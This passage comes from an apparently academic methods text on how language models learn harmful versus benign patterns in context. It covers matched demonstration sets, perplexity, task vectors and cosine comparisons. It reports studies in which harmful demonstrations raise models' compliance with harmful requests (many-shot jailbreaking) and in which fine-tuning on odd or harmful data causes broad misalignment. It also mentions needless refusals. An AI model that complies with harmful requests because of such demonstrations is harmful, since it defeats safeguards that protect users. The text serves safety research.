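The comparison depends on the gap within the gardening pair being about as large as the gap within the finance pair. The researcher should measure both gaps by the standardised difference in length, the distance between sentence embeddings, and the AUC of a full-text classifier. Suppose the classifier separates the finance answers at 90% and the gardening answers at 65%. The two gardening sets are then too similar, which will make harm look more distinctive than it is. A more pervasive preference for pots would widen the gardening gap and bring it closer to the finance gap. The sets also need to be similarly improbable under the model, which requires measurements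 on the model itself.

One reference pair gives only one figure, which might be unusual. More pairs are easy to write, because the same gardening questions can have answers that favour evergreens, native species or edible plants. Results from several pairs show whether the finance result falls outside the ordinary range. It also helps to split the sound finance set randomly in half and compare the halves. Any difference between them comes from the choice of examples, so the experiment can't detect an effect of harm much smaller than this difference.

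### Freezing the sets

Each of these decisions can favour one answer, and a researcher who sees an untidy result from one batch of demonstrations can usually find a reason to drop it. To guard against this, researchers can freeze the pairs, their order, the templates, the test questions and the exclusion rules before running the main experiment. Publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, lets others confirm that nothing changed afterwards.

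Liu and colleagues followed much of this practice in their test with new questions. They decided on the exclusions before generating any replies, selected the questions with a public hashing rule, and fixed all four templates before the full run. They also excluded two questions they had used while developing the templates.

Researchers studying a model's internals should also split the pool before looking at activations, reserving some pairs for locating components and others for testing them. Otherwise a head may appear important only because of quirks in the examples used to select it. Near-duplicates must go on the same side of the split. Askin and colleagues removed them by discarding any example whose sentence embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.92 with that of an example they had already kept.

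Each side of the split then needs enough separate draws. For their main result, Liu and colleagues used an exact sign-flip test, which computes how often randomly reversing the signs of the draws' effects would produce an average at least as far from zero as the real one. If all *n* effects have the same sign, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^n$. With ten draws, the p-value can be as low as 0.002, as theirs was. With three, it can't go below 0.25 however large the effect is, and at least six are needed to get below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

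## Separating harm from unfamiliarity and from conflict with training

Reckless and sound answers that match in topic, style, length, format and order can still differ in ways other than harm. The reckless answers may be rarer in the text the model learned from, and they contradict what developers later trained it to say. Either difference could change the model's internal activity even if the model has no mechanism specific to harm. For example, an attention head that responds to any surprising answer, or to any departure from the model's usual behaviour, would respond more to reckless advice.

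Unfamiliarity and conflict with training often occur together, but not always. Advice to bet everything on one share is common on internet forums, so a model may have read plenty of it during pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. Developers discouraged it only in post-training, when they taught the model to behave as an assistant. Sound advice that ends with the name of a colour is rare, but developers are unlikely to have trained the model against it.

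### Measuring unfamiliarity

Counting how often a text occurs in the training data rarely works as a measure of familiarity. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, searched the training data of OPT, an open-weight model, for 108 ways of asking for the topic of a news story. Only nine appeared word for word. They instead used the probability the model assigns to a text, which can be measured without access to the training data and can be high even when that data contains only near matches.

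For an answer *y* of *T* tokens to a question *x*, the usual measure is the average log-probability per token:

$$s(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model reads the question and the answer up to each token, and the researcher records the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity, $e^{-s}$, expresses the average log-probability $s$ on another scale. An average of −2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's predictions were as uncertain as an even choice among 7.4 tokens. An average of −3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20.

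Gonen and colleagues computed perplexity over the task's input but not the label. In the finance example, the questions are identical, so only the answers need scoring.

Two answers can have the same average log-probability even if their improbable tokens are distributed differently. Suppose a sound answer has 39 tokens with a log-probability of −2 and a final colour word at −10. Its average is −2.2, the same as that of a reckless answer with every token at −2.2. The two could affect attention heads quite differently, because only the sound answer contains a very improbable token. Researchers should therefore compare the least probable tokens as well as the averages. If these tokens differ too much, a rule that puts a colour in every sentence would spread the improbable tokens more evenly.

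Gonen and colleagues tested about a hundred wordings per task and found that more familiar prompts, meaning those with lower perplexity, usually performed better. With the largest OPT model, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77 for classifying news. For film reviews, however, the same model gave the correct label a slightly higher probability when perplexity was higher (a correlation of 0.35). *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) describes a similar pattern for one template across four datasets, with accuracy rising from 57% to 73% as perplexity fell from 24.6 to 13.7. The datasets may also have differed in difficulty, so familiarity need not explain the whole gain.

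Perplexity looks less useful in later work on chat models. For *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each of a set of everyday requests. Llama-2-70B-chat's score against a reference model averaged 9% on the worst wording of each request and 55% on the best, but perplexity did not reliably predict which wording would do badly. Using perplexity to compare different models is riskier still. *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (2022) found that perplexity predicted few-shot performance poorly across models trained on different data, although the two correlated well over the training of a single model.

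Most of this evidence concerns the wording of instructions, not the content of demonstrations. A model may learn less from unfamiliar demonstrations because it processes them less well, or it may learn more because an answer it would hardly ever give is strong evidence that the prompt calls for something unusual. Because the direction of the bias is hard to predict, matching the sets on familiarity is safer than guessing at a correction afterwards.

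### Matching without removing the effect

Perplexity alone can't separate unfamiliarity from conflict with training. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) treats high perplexity as a sign that text differs from the training data, and predicts that wrongly labelled demonstrations will have high perplexity because they contradict patterns learned in training. In a post-trained model, an answer's low probability could mean that it was rare in pretraining, that developers trained the model against it, or both.

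Measuring the same answers in the base model, the version that has had only pretraining, helps to separate them. The base model's score indicates unfamiliarity, and the fall in the score after post-training indicates conflict. Some of that fall has nothing to do with harm, because post-training also gives a model a house style. In small models trained on artificial data, Arora and colleagues found that preference training lowered the probability even of the text it was meant to favour. The fall for sound answers in the same style should therefore be subtracted:

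$$\text{conflict} = \big[s_{\text{base}} - s_{\text{post}}\big]_{\text{reckless}} - \big[s_{\text{base}} - s_{\text{post}}\big]_{\text{sound}}$$

Researchers should give both models the answers in the same plain question-and-answer layout, because a chat template may be unfamiliar to a base model. If the developer hasn't released the base model, a similar model that hasn't had safety training is a rough substitute.

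The reckless answers should be matched with the benign set that also teaches something new. The researcher can write several sets of sound answers, each following a different odd rule, score them all in the base model, and keep the set whose scores have about the same average and spread as those of the reckless answers. Matching the scores in the post-trained model instead can go wrong, even though that is the model under study, as the following invented figures show.

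| Average log-probability per token | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reckless advice | −2.2 | −3.1 |
| Sound advice ending with a colour | −2.2 | −2.4 |

The two sets are equally familiar to the base model, but post-training has lowered the reckless set's scores. One way to equalise the scores in the right-hand column is to keep only the reckless answers that score about −2.4. Post-training hardly affected these answers, probably because they are the mildest, so keeping only them would remove much of the harm. Another way is to find less familiar benign answers that score −3.1. If post-training lowered their scores by 0.2, as it did for the original benign set, they would score −2.9 in the base model, making the benign set less familiar than the reckless one.

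Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that social scientists distort their estimates when they control for something the treatment may have changed. Here, developers trained the model against an answer because it was harmful, which lowered the answer's probability, and the lower probability may in turn affect how the model processes the answer. Holding the probability fixed removes any such effect from the comparison.

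Such a match can hide an effect, but it can also exaggerate or reverse one, so it is not necessarily cautious. *Not always towards the null*, a methods paper from epidemiology, shows this for adjusting for an intermediate step. Its example is adjusting for smoking when estimating the total effect of education on breast cancer. If the direct path and the path through the intermediate step work in opposite directions, the effect that remains after blocking one can be larger than the total effect.

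Matching on the post-trained model's probabilities answers the narrower question of whether harm has an effect beyond making an answer improbable. This can be a useful secondary analysis, but a null result would not show that harmful and benign learning work the same way.

It is safer to measure a nuisance variable before the process under study could have altered it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) did this for fine-tuning, measuring how close each test prompt was to the harmful training data in a model's activations before fine-tuning began. After fine-tuning, prompts that had been further away tended to produce replies that were less "evil", with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset.

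### Crossing harm with the model's default

Matching on familiarity leaves the problem of conflict with the model's usual behaviour. A two-by-two design deals with it by varying harm and conflict separately. A counter-default demonstration is one whose answer, harmful or not, differs from what the model would say unprompted. The finance example fills the four cells like this:

| | Default answers | Counter-default answers |
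|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | Sound advice | Sound advice ending with a colour |
| **Harmful** | Refusals of harmful requests | Reckless advice |

Comparing plain sound advice with the colour-ending version isolates the learning of a new but harmless pattern. Comparing the colour-ending version with reckless advice isolates harm as far as possible, because the model learns from both sets to do something it would not otherwise do. A claim that harmful learning has its own mechanism depends mainly on this second comparison. Comparing reckless advice with plain sound advice is simplest to run, but it mixes harm with unfamiliarity.

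The refusals show the effect of harmful subject matter when there is no new behaviour to learn. For finance, the requests might ask for help hiding income from the tax office. A head that responds to these demonstrations and to reckless advice, but not to either benign set, may be detecting danger without learning anything.

If *M* is any measure of a component's activity or importance, the four cells also give an interaction:

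$$\big[M_{\text{reckless}} - M_{\text{refusals}}\big] - \big[M_{\text{colour}} - M_{\text{sound}}\big]$$

A value near zero would suggest that going against the default has the same effect with and without harm. This result needs careful interpretation because the harm is in the answers in the reckless set but in the requests in the refusal set. The two sets also contain different questions, so their topics are again mismatched.

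A jailbreaking study can fill the cells more neatly because each pair of cells shares the same requests. Harmful requests appear with either refusals or compliant answers, and ordinary requests appear with either helpful answers or needless refusals. The needless refusals form the benign counter-default cell. Off-by-one addition, where every demonstrated sum is one too high, is another benign counter-default task.

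For reckless advice, researchers could also reverse the model's default. Li and colleagues fine-tuned several open-weight models on risky financial advice. In a model that has learned to give such advice, the same reckless demonstrations match the default and the same sound ones conflict with it. A head that responds to reckless advice in the original model and to sound advice in the fine-tuned one would be tracking conflict with the default, while a head that responds to reckless advice in both would be tracking something about the advice's content. Fine-tuning may change the heads themselves, so this check can support the main comparison but can't replace it.

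Work on fine-tuning also shows that results can be misleading without a benign counter-default cell. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for badly played music, and the models became misaligned more broadly. Variations on the dataset suggested that the tastes' unpopularity was the cause.

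Li and colleagues then compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different data. In a Qwen model, the direction from bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the direction from harmless but unpopular tastes. When they rewrote the medical advice as computer code, the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.46 with the original medical direction. Changing the format of the harmful data therefore altered the direction more than switching to harmless data did. A researcher who had compared only bad medical advice with good might have concluded that the direction was specific to harmful training data.

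The similarity of 0.80 shows that an odd preference may have harmful effects. It doesn't show that harmful and harmless learning share a mechanism, because both models had become misaligned and the method is designed to find a direction that accompanies misalignment. The colour rule is a better choice than an unpopular taste because it is unusual without being objectionable, but researchers should still check that demonstrations of it don't make the model's financial advice more reckless.

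### Mixing harmful and ordinary demonstrations

Dai and Patel mixed harmful and ordinary demonstrations in one prompt and then made a new harmful request. Their experiments provide the most detailed behavioural evidence on what models learn from the two kinds of demonstration.

Their harmful pool held 1,492 explicitly harmful requests, which a language model had filtered from a public collection. The main benign pool held everyday requests. Two further pools served as checks, one with harmless requests that sound dangerous and the other with safe rewrites of the harmful requests. A model modified not to refuse wrote the answers for all four pools. The separate test set contained 1,404 harmful requests from three benchmarks, each run with two random samples of demonstrations.

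A classifier marked each reply as a refusal or not, and any reply that wasn't a refusal counted as compliance, even if it was evasive or garbled. Without demonstrations, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 10.3% of the test requests, OLMo-3.1-32B with 15.7%, Gemma-4-31B with 22.4% and Llama-3.1-8B with 33.8%, so Llama had no refusal to unlearn for about a third of the requests.

Dai and Patel set out three hypotheses about how the chance of compliance depends on the number of benign demonstrations, $N_b$, and harmful ones, $N_h$. Under the total-count hypothesis, the model learns from the prompt only that the assistant complies, so compliance depends on the sum $N_b + N_h$. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only $N_h$ matters, because the model answers benign requests anyway and benign demonstrations therefore carry no information. Under the joint-count hypothesis, both numbers matter, and benign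 demonstrations may increase or reduce compliance.

To test the total-count hypothesis, they fixed the total number of demonstrations at six values between 4 and 128 and varied the harmful share from none to all. Compliance changed significantly with the harmful share at every total for Llama, OLMo and Gemma, which would not have happened if only the total mattered. For GPT-OSS, it changed significantly at four of the six totals when the benign demonstrations were everyday requests, but at none when they were safe rewrites. The evidence against the hypothesis is therefore much weaker for GPT-OSS.

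They then held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of ordinary ones, and fitted a logistic regression:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{comply}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h+1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b+1)$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. A β₂ of zero would support the harmful-count hypothesis, a positive value would mean amplification, and a negative value would mean dilution. The last column of the table gives the change in the odds of compliance that each coefficient implies when the number of ordinary demonstrations in a prompt rises from 0 to 31.

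| Model | β₂ | Change in odds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | −50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | −46% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, final version | −0.012 | −4% (not significant) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | +12% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B after supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | +38% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B after preference optimisation | −0.011 | −4% (not significant) |

The dilution in Gemma and Llama is large. The result for the final OLMo model is not significant, but with about 42,000 observations the estimate is precise enough to rule out all but a small effect. The GPT-OSS result is more doubtful (p = 0.011). The same test requests recur throughout the data, so a standard test that treats every reply as independent will overstate the evidence.

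Adding ordinary demonstrations also made the prompts longer. Each safe rewrite matches its harmful demonstration in length, but the rewrites can't control for the length of the whole prompt, which can itself affect refusal. A condition with the same amount of neutral filler would show how much of the dilution comes from the content of the ordinary demonstrations.

OLMo's developers published the model at several stages of post-training, so Dai and Patel could see when the pattern arose. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written answers, ordinary demonstrations made harmful compliance more likely. The effect vanished after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and did not return after the last stage, reinforcement learning. At the earliest stage, the model seems to have learned from harmless examples to be more cooperative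 in general. Dai and Patel leave open whether its representations also changed. The comparison covers only one model family. It also can't show that preference optimisation itself removed the effect, because each stage used different data as well as a different method.

The recency effect described earlier depended on the proportion of harmful demonstrations as well as their position. With equal numbers of harmful and ordinary demonstrations, placing the harmful ones in the middle of the prompt had about as little effect as placing them at the start, and alternating or shuffling them gave results between those and placing them last. When a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful, Gemma complied 51% of the time if they came last and 22% to 32% in other orders. When three quarters were harmful, alternating them produced slightly more compliance than putting them last, at 72.5% against 68.3%.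 The main experiments always put the harmful demonstrations last, so the regression describes prompts in which the ordinary ones were furthest from the test request.

These experiments compare opposite corners of the two-by-two design, complying with harmful requests (harmful and counter-default) and answering ordinary ones (benign and default). Dai and Patel conclude from their alternative pools that the harmfulness of the demonstrated requests, rather than their topic or style, drives the effect. But nearly all the benign demonstrations, whichever pool they came from, showed the model doing what it would have done anyway, so conflict with training could also explain the results.

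The harmless requests that sound dangerous come closest to filling the gap, because models sometimes refuse them by mistake. A researcher could select the ones that a particular model refuses without demonstrations and use compliant answers to them as the benign counter-default set.

### Scoring both kinds of learning in one prompt

Dai and Patel opened their demonstrated answers with fixed phrases, one neutral and one expressing willingness to help, which let them measure harmless learning in the same setting.

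In Llama, the share of harmful demonstrations affected compliance much more than it affected copying of the neutral phrase. With 64 demonstrations, Llama copied the phrase 86% to 92% of the time at every harmful share, and usually did so even when it refused. Its compliance, measured without the phrase, ranged from 10.5 points below its level without demonstrations, when a quarter were harmful, to 17 points above, when three quarters were. In Gemma, compliance rose by 34 to 42 points, but the neutral phrase appeared in fewer than 3% of replies.

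If researchers score harmful learning in one prompt and benign learning in another, any difference between the prompts may affect the comparison. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* scored them separately, tracking the probability of harmful answers on jailbreak prompts and checking benign learning with a task in which strings of ones and zeros become strings of "odd" and "even". The task served its purpose of checking that fine-tuning against jailbreaks had not destroyed in-context learning. But it differs from a jailbreak in almost every way, so a component that mattered for only one of the two might be responding to digits or dialogue rather than to harmfulness.

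In the finance example, each demonstration could give reckless advice and end with the name of a colour. The researcher scores every reply for both recklessness and the colour, so the prompt, its length, the test question and the activations are the same for both scores. The order of the demonstrations can't favour either pattern, because every demonstration contains both. When the researcher later alters a component of the model, they can measure the effects on harmful and benign learning in the same replies.

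The two patterns may still affect each other. In Dai and Patel's experiment, opening the demonstrated answers with the willing phrase raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. A model could also learn a single reckless persona that names colours, and both scores would then measure that persona. To check for this, the researcher needs four versions of the prompt, with reckless or sound advice, each with and without the colour. If the colour is equally easy to learn from reckless and sound demonstrations, and recklessness is equally easy to learn with and without the colour, the patterns are separate enough to compare.

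The marker also has to fit any reply the model might give. GPT-OSS hardly ever copied the demonstrated phrases, because it answered harmful requests with a standard refusal. A score of zero there may reflect the refusal template more than learning. The finance example is easier, since a colour can be added just as easily to the end of reckless advice as to the end of sound advice.

Splitting the replies by outcome again conditions on something the demonstrations affected, in this case whether Gemma refused. Gemma almost never used the willing phrase when it refused, but it probably refused the more blatant requests, so its refusals and its compliant replies were responses to different kinds of requests. The contrast therefore can't show that the decision to refuse caused the phrase to disappear.

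A better summary counts all four combinations of advice (reckless or sound) and colour (present or absent) over every test question. To measure colour learning independently of the advice, the researcher can also supply a fixed answer after the demonstrations and measure the probability that a colour comes next. Comparing a reckless fixed answer with a sound one shows whether the colour depends on the content before it.

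### Equating the strength of learning

Suppose eight demonstrations of naming a colour make the model do so in 95% of its replies, but eight demonstrations of reckless advice make it give such advice in only 20%. The colour task will probably show stronger internal effects simply because the model has learned it better. Before comparing mechanisms, researchers should choose the number of demonstrations for each task so that the model learns both equally well.

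The learning law from Bigelow and colleagues is a convenient tool. Without any intervention on the activations, it gives the log-odds that the model follows the demonstrated pattern after *N* demonstrations as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *b* is the log-odds before any demonstrations, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes each further demonstration count for less. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number at which the model follows the pattern half the time:

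$$N^{*} = \left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the law to average behaviour at 25 prompt lengths from 0 to 128 demonstrations, with 100 random sequences for each length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the law's predictions of *N\** and the observed values was 0.97.

Their results also show that harmful patterns don't always take longer to learn. Llama took many more demonstrations to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news, a mild task, than to adopt a harmful persona. The 70-billion-parameter version picked up personas from a handful of examples. Researchers therefore need a separate curve for each pattern in each model. The personas required only yes-or-no answers, so researchers would have to check that the law still fits open-ended advice.

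In an invented example, two curves both have α = 0.5. For reckless advice, *b* = −6 and γ = 1.5, so *N\**, the number of demonstrations at which the model follows the pattern half the time, is 16. For the colour rule, *b* = −4 and γ = 2, so *N\** is 4.

The model can reach equal rates after learning different amounts. To reach 50%, the reckless demonstrations had to raise the log-odds by 6 and the colour demonstrations by only 4. Nine colour demonstrations would also raise the log-odds by 6, but the model would then name a colour 88% of the time. If post-training has made reckless advice less likely at the outset, as the evidence so far suggests, no choice of how many demonstrations to use can equalise both the final rate and the change in log-odds. It is sensible to run the internal comparison twice, matching the final rate in one and the change in the other, and to trust only differences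 that appear in both.

Using unequal numbers of demonstrations also makes the prompts differ in length again. Adding sound answers without a colour to the colour set would equalise the length, but each one is evidence against the rule. Putting unrelated text before the shorter set is less of a problem, but the prompts still differ. The cleanest solution is to pilot several odd rules and choose one that the model learns at about the same rate as reckless advice. The rule should also be as familiar to the model as the reckless answers are, so researchers may have to try many rules.

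Adjusting the number of demonstrations is less risky than matching on the post-trained model's probabilities, because it leaves the demonstrations unchanged and doesn't select the mildest ones. But it still removes one consequence of post-training, which is that harmful patterns may need more examples. Researchers should therefore also report the comparison with equal numbers of demonstrations.

The baseline also needs to be chosen carefully. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared two demonstrations of a copying task with a scrambled prefix of the same length. The demonstrations gave higher accuracy in all 24 tests on models above the smallest size, but this comparison can't separate the benefit of good examples from the damage done by scrambled ones. An empty prompt avoids that damage but differs in length. Using the same number of demonstrations with plain, sound answers matches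 the length, but such demonstrations can suppress harmful behaviour, as they did in Llama and Gemma. Reporting the gain over both an empty prompt and plain, sound answers shows how much the result depends on the baseline.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), a study of harmless counter-default learning, is a good template for collecting the curves. For each task and setting, it used ten fixed sets of demonstrations at each of six sizes from 1 to 32, with the same sets for every test question. It kept the instructions constant and balanced the labels so that a model could not improve just by favouring the more common answer. Very long prompts are best avoided. Arora and colleagues discarded the last tenth of the context window because they found that many models deteriorated near its end.

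The target should lie in the middle of the scale, perhaps between 40% and 70%, so that later interventions can raise or lower both kinds of learning. Researchers should also decide in advance how close a match they need. With 200 independent test questions per set and rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 800 questions per set. Replies that share demonstrations are not fully independent, so the real margin is wider.

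The questions used to choose the numbers should not appear in the main experiment. Two rates may match in a pilot partly by luck, and fresh questions will show whether the match holds. If it doesn't, the researcher should choose new numbers and test them on another fresh set of questions. The researcher should not drop the replies in which the model failed to learn, because the demonstrations influenced which replies those were.

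## Comparing task vectors from harmful and benign demonstrations

Once the harmful and benign demonstrations are matched and the model learns equally well from both, a researcher can compare the activations they produce, usually task vectors, which are internal activations that carry the demonstrated task. If reckless financial advice and a harmless rule yield similar vectors, the model may represent the two in the same way. Similarity alone is weak evidence of this, however, because prompts in the same format tend to produce similar vectors whatever they teach.

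### Extracting a vector

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) introduced task vectors and tested whether a model handles demonstrations in two stages. In this account, the early layers compress the demonstrations into a single vector, θ, and the later layers apply θ to the query without using the demonstrations directly.

A typical prompt was "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". To extract the task vector θ, Hendel and colleagues replaced the query with a dummy such as "Plum" and recorded the residual stream at the last arrow after some layer *L*. They then gave the model only a new query and an arrow, and overwrote the arrow's activation at layer *L* with θ. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy reached with demonstrations, compared with 10% to 20% with neither demonstrations nor θ. They chose *L*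 by testing different layers on separate data, and an intermediate layer worked best in every model.

The dummy query keeps information about the test question out of the vector. This is especially important in a study of harm, because a dangerous request at the end of the prompt itself affects the activations. In the finance example, the extraction prompts for both sets should end with the same bland questions.

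A function vector uses only the attention heads that affect the answer. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began by averaging each head's output over the prompts $P_t$ for a task *t*:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Here $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is what head *j* in layer *ℓ* adds to the residual stream at the last token of prompt *p*. They then corrupted the prompts by shuffling the answers among the demonstrations, so that the pairs no longer taught the rule. In each corrupted prompt $\tilde p$, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer *y*. This change is the head's causal indirect effect:

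$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

If the correct answer has a probability of 4% in the corrupted prompt and 10% after the replacement, the effect is 0.06. Todd and colleagues averaged the effects over prompts and tasks, selected the heads with the highest averages, and called this set $\mathcal{A}$. It contained 10 heads in GPT-J and 20 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The function vector is the sum of their average outputs:

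$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Adding this vector to GPT-J's residual stream in prompts without demonstrations raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding the average of a whole layer's activations raised it only to 9.5%. The test included only queries that the model could answer with ten demonstrations, so the figures measure how much of the model's learned ability the vector restores.

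### Adapting the methods to advice

Both methods were designed for one-word answers, but reckless advice has no single correct word. Researchers can instead measure the log-probability of a fixed answer that follows the demonstrated pattern, minus that of a fixed answer that doesn't. For the benign rule, the two answers can be identical except for the colour. Moving the colour to the start of the answer also helps, because a rule that applies only at the end may have little effect at the token where the researcher extracts the vector.

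Shuffling the answers would leave both patterns in these prompts, because reckless answers are still reckless after the wrong questions, and answers that start with a colour still do. Plain, sound answers make a better baseline because they lack both patterns. Since they can also suppress harmful behaviour, a second baseline is worth running. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, used three baselines: random tokens, real text, and instructions for other tasks, all about as long and as probable as the original prompts. The choice of baseline made little difference to which attention heads ranked highest.

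Todd and colleagues computed their averages only from prompts that the model answered correctly. In a study of reckless advice, the same filter would keep the questions most likely to get a reckless answer and drop the rest, so averaging over all prompts is safer.

The benign demonstrations must also change the model's behaviour. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a vector as successfully formed if inserting it brings performance close to the level reached with demonstrations and above the level reached without them. Ordinary sound advice can't pass this test because the model already gives it without demonstrations, so researchers should compare reckless advice with gardening advice that opens with a colour. For the same reason, the benign reference pair, which shows how much two harmless sets differ, should consist of this colour set and a set of gardening advice that always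 involves pots.

For the cosine comparison, both function vectors should come from the same set of heads, such as every head selected for either task. Otherwise the vectors could differ just because the heads differ.

### From a raw cosine to a meaningful one

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

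Cosine similarity is 1 when two task vectors point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. Suppose the vectors for reckless advice and the colour rule have a cosine similarity of 0.85, while those for two unrelated benign tasks in the same format have 0.84. The 0.85 is then not strong evidence of a shared representation, because nearly all the similarity comes from what every prompt in that format has in common.

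Subtracting the average vector over many tasks in the same format removes most of the common part:

$$v'_t = v_t - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{T}} v_s$$

The average used for centring must cover many tasks, because if it covers only the two under comparison, the centred vectors are exact opposites and their cosine is always −1. With ten equally dissimilar tasks, the centred cosine between any two is about −0.11, and it approaches zero as the number of tasks grows.

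The researcher also needs to estimate the highest cosine possible given the noise in the vectors. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors for each task, using different demonstrations and dummy queries. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks, but not identical. To estimate the maximum, the researcher randomly divides a task's demonstrations into two halves, extracts a vector from each, and computes the cosine between them. Half-sized samples are noisier, so all the other comparisons should use them too.

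The table gives invented results for all four comparisons. The centred values are for vectors that have the same length and share one common component. Centring these vectors changes a raw cosine *r* to $(r - c)/(1 - c)$, where *c* is the raw cosine between unrelated tasks.

| Comparison | Raw cosine | Centred cosine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reckless finance and colour-rule finance | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Two unrelated benign tasks | 0.84 | 0.00 |
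| Pot gardening and colour-rule gardening | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Two halves of the same set | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Dividing by the ceiling corrects for noise. If the two sets have different ceilings, the divisor is the square root of their product. The corrected similarity is about 0.07 for the finance pair and 0.43 for the gardening pair. Since the two sets in each pair share a topic, and one slants the advice while the other adds a word, these figures would suggest that the model represents reckless advice in an unusual way. The difference between the pairs is much smaller in the raw cosines, which are 0.85 and 0.90.

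Before drawing that conclusion, the researcher should repeat the whole procedure with several draws of demonstrations and several reference pairs. The result should also hold in neighbouring layers, because testing every layer and reporting only the most striking result would exaggerate the effect.

### Separating harm from topic, format and length

Task vectors can reflect the wording of the demonstrations as well as the task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations in the prompt. If so, demonstrations that share a topic would produce partly similar vectors even if the tasks differ.

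Format can have an even larger effect. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors resemble each other far more when they share a format than when they share a relation, such as a word and its opposite. The vectors also carried traces of their format into new prompts. When added to one English test prompt, the antonym vector from French demonstrations made French words more likely, and the one from multiple-choice demonstrations raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points.

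Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, to find out what the vectors represented. In RSA, the researcher builds a similarity matrix from the cosine similarity between the activations for every pair of prompts. A second matrix, the design matrix, has a 1 for each pair that shares some attribute, such as the relation, and a 0 for every other pair. The rank correlation between the two matrices measures how strongly sharing that attribute is associated with having similar activations.

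The same method can separate harm from other attributes if the prompts vary them independently. For example, a study could use two rules, giving reckless advice and opening with a colour, and apply both to finance and to sport. In a hypothetical result, task vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.90 when their prompts share only a topic, 0.60 when they share only a rule, and 0.50 when they share neither. Sharing a topic therefore adds 0.40 to the similarity, and sharing a rule adds 0.10. A study that used only finance prompts could not estimate the effect of topic.

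This example still can't isolate harm, because the two reckless sets share a rule as well as being harmful. The researcher needs several harmful rules and several benign ones, and can then fit all the attributes together:

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \beta_0 + \beta_H H_{ij} + \beta_R R_{ij} + \beta_C C_{ij} + \beta_T T_{ij} + \beta_F F_{ij} + \beta_L |L_i - L_j| + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

For each pair of prompts *i* and *j*, *H* is 1 if both are harmful, *R* is 1 if they teach the same rule, and likewise *C* if both go against the model's default, *T* if they share a topic, and *F* if they share a format. $L_i$ and $L_j$ are the prompts' lengths. The coefficient of interest is $\beta_H$, the extra similarity between harmful prompts that the other attributes don't explain. If some prompts present the answers as demonstrations and others present them as documents, framing needs its own term, because Liu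 and colleagues found that it changed the effect of the same harmful text.

An ordinary significance test would give p-values that are far too small, because the half a million or so pairs from a thousand prompts overlap, and harm varies only from rule to rule. A better test reassigns the label "harmful" among the rules in every possible way. The p-value is then the fraction of assignments for which $\beta_H$ is at least as large as it is under the true labels. With three harmful and three benign rules there are only 20 assignments, so the p-value can't fall below 0.05. Four of each give 70 assignments and a minimum of about 0.014.

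### Comparing the attention heads

Two function vectors can differ because different attention heads produce them or because the same heads produce different outputs. Comparing which heads contribute to each vector helps distinguish these cases.

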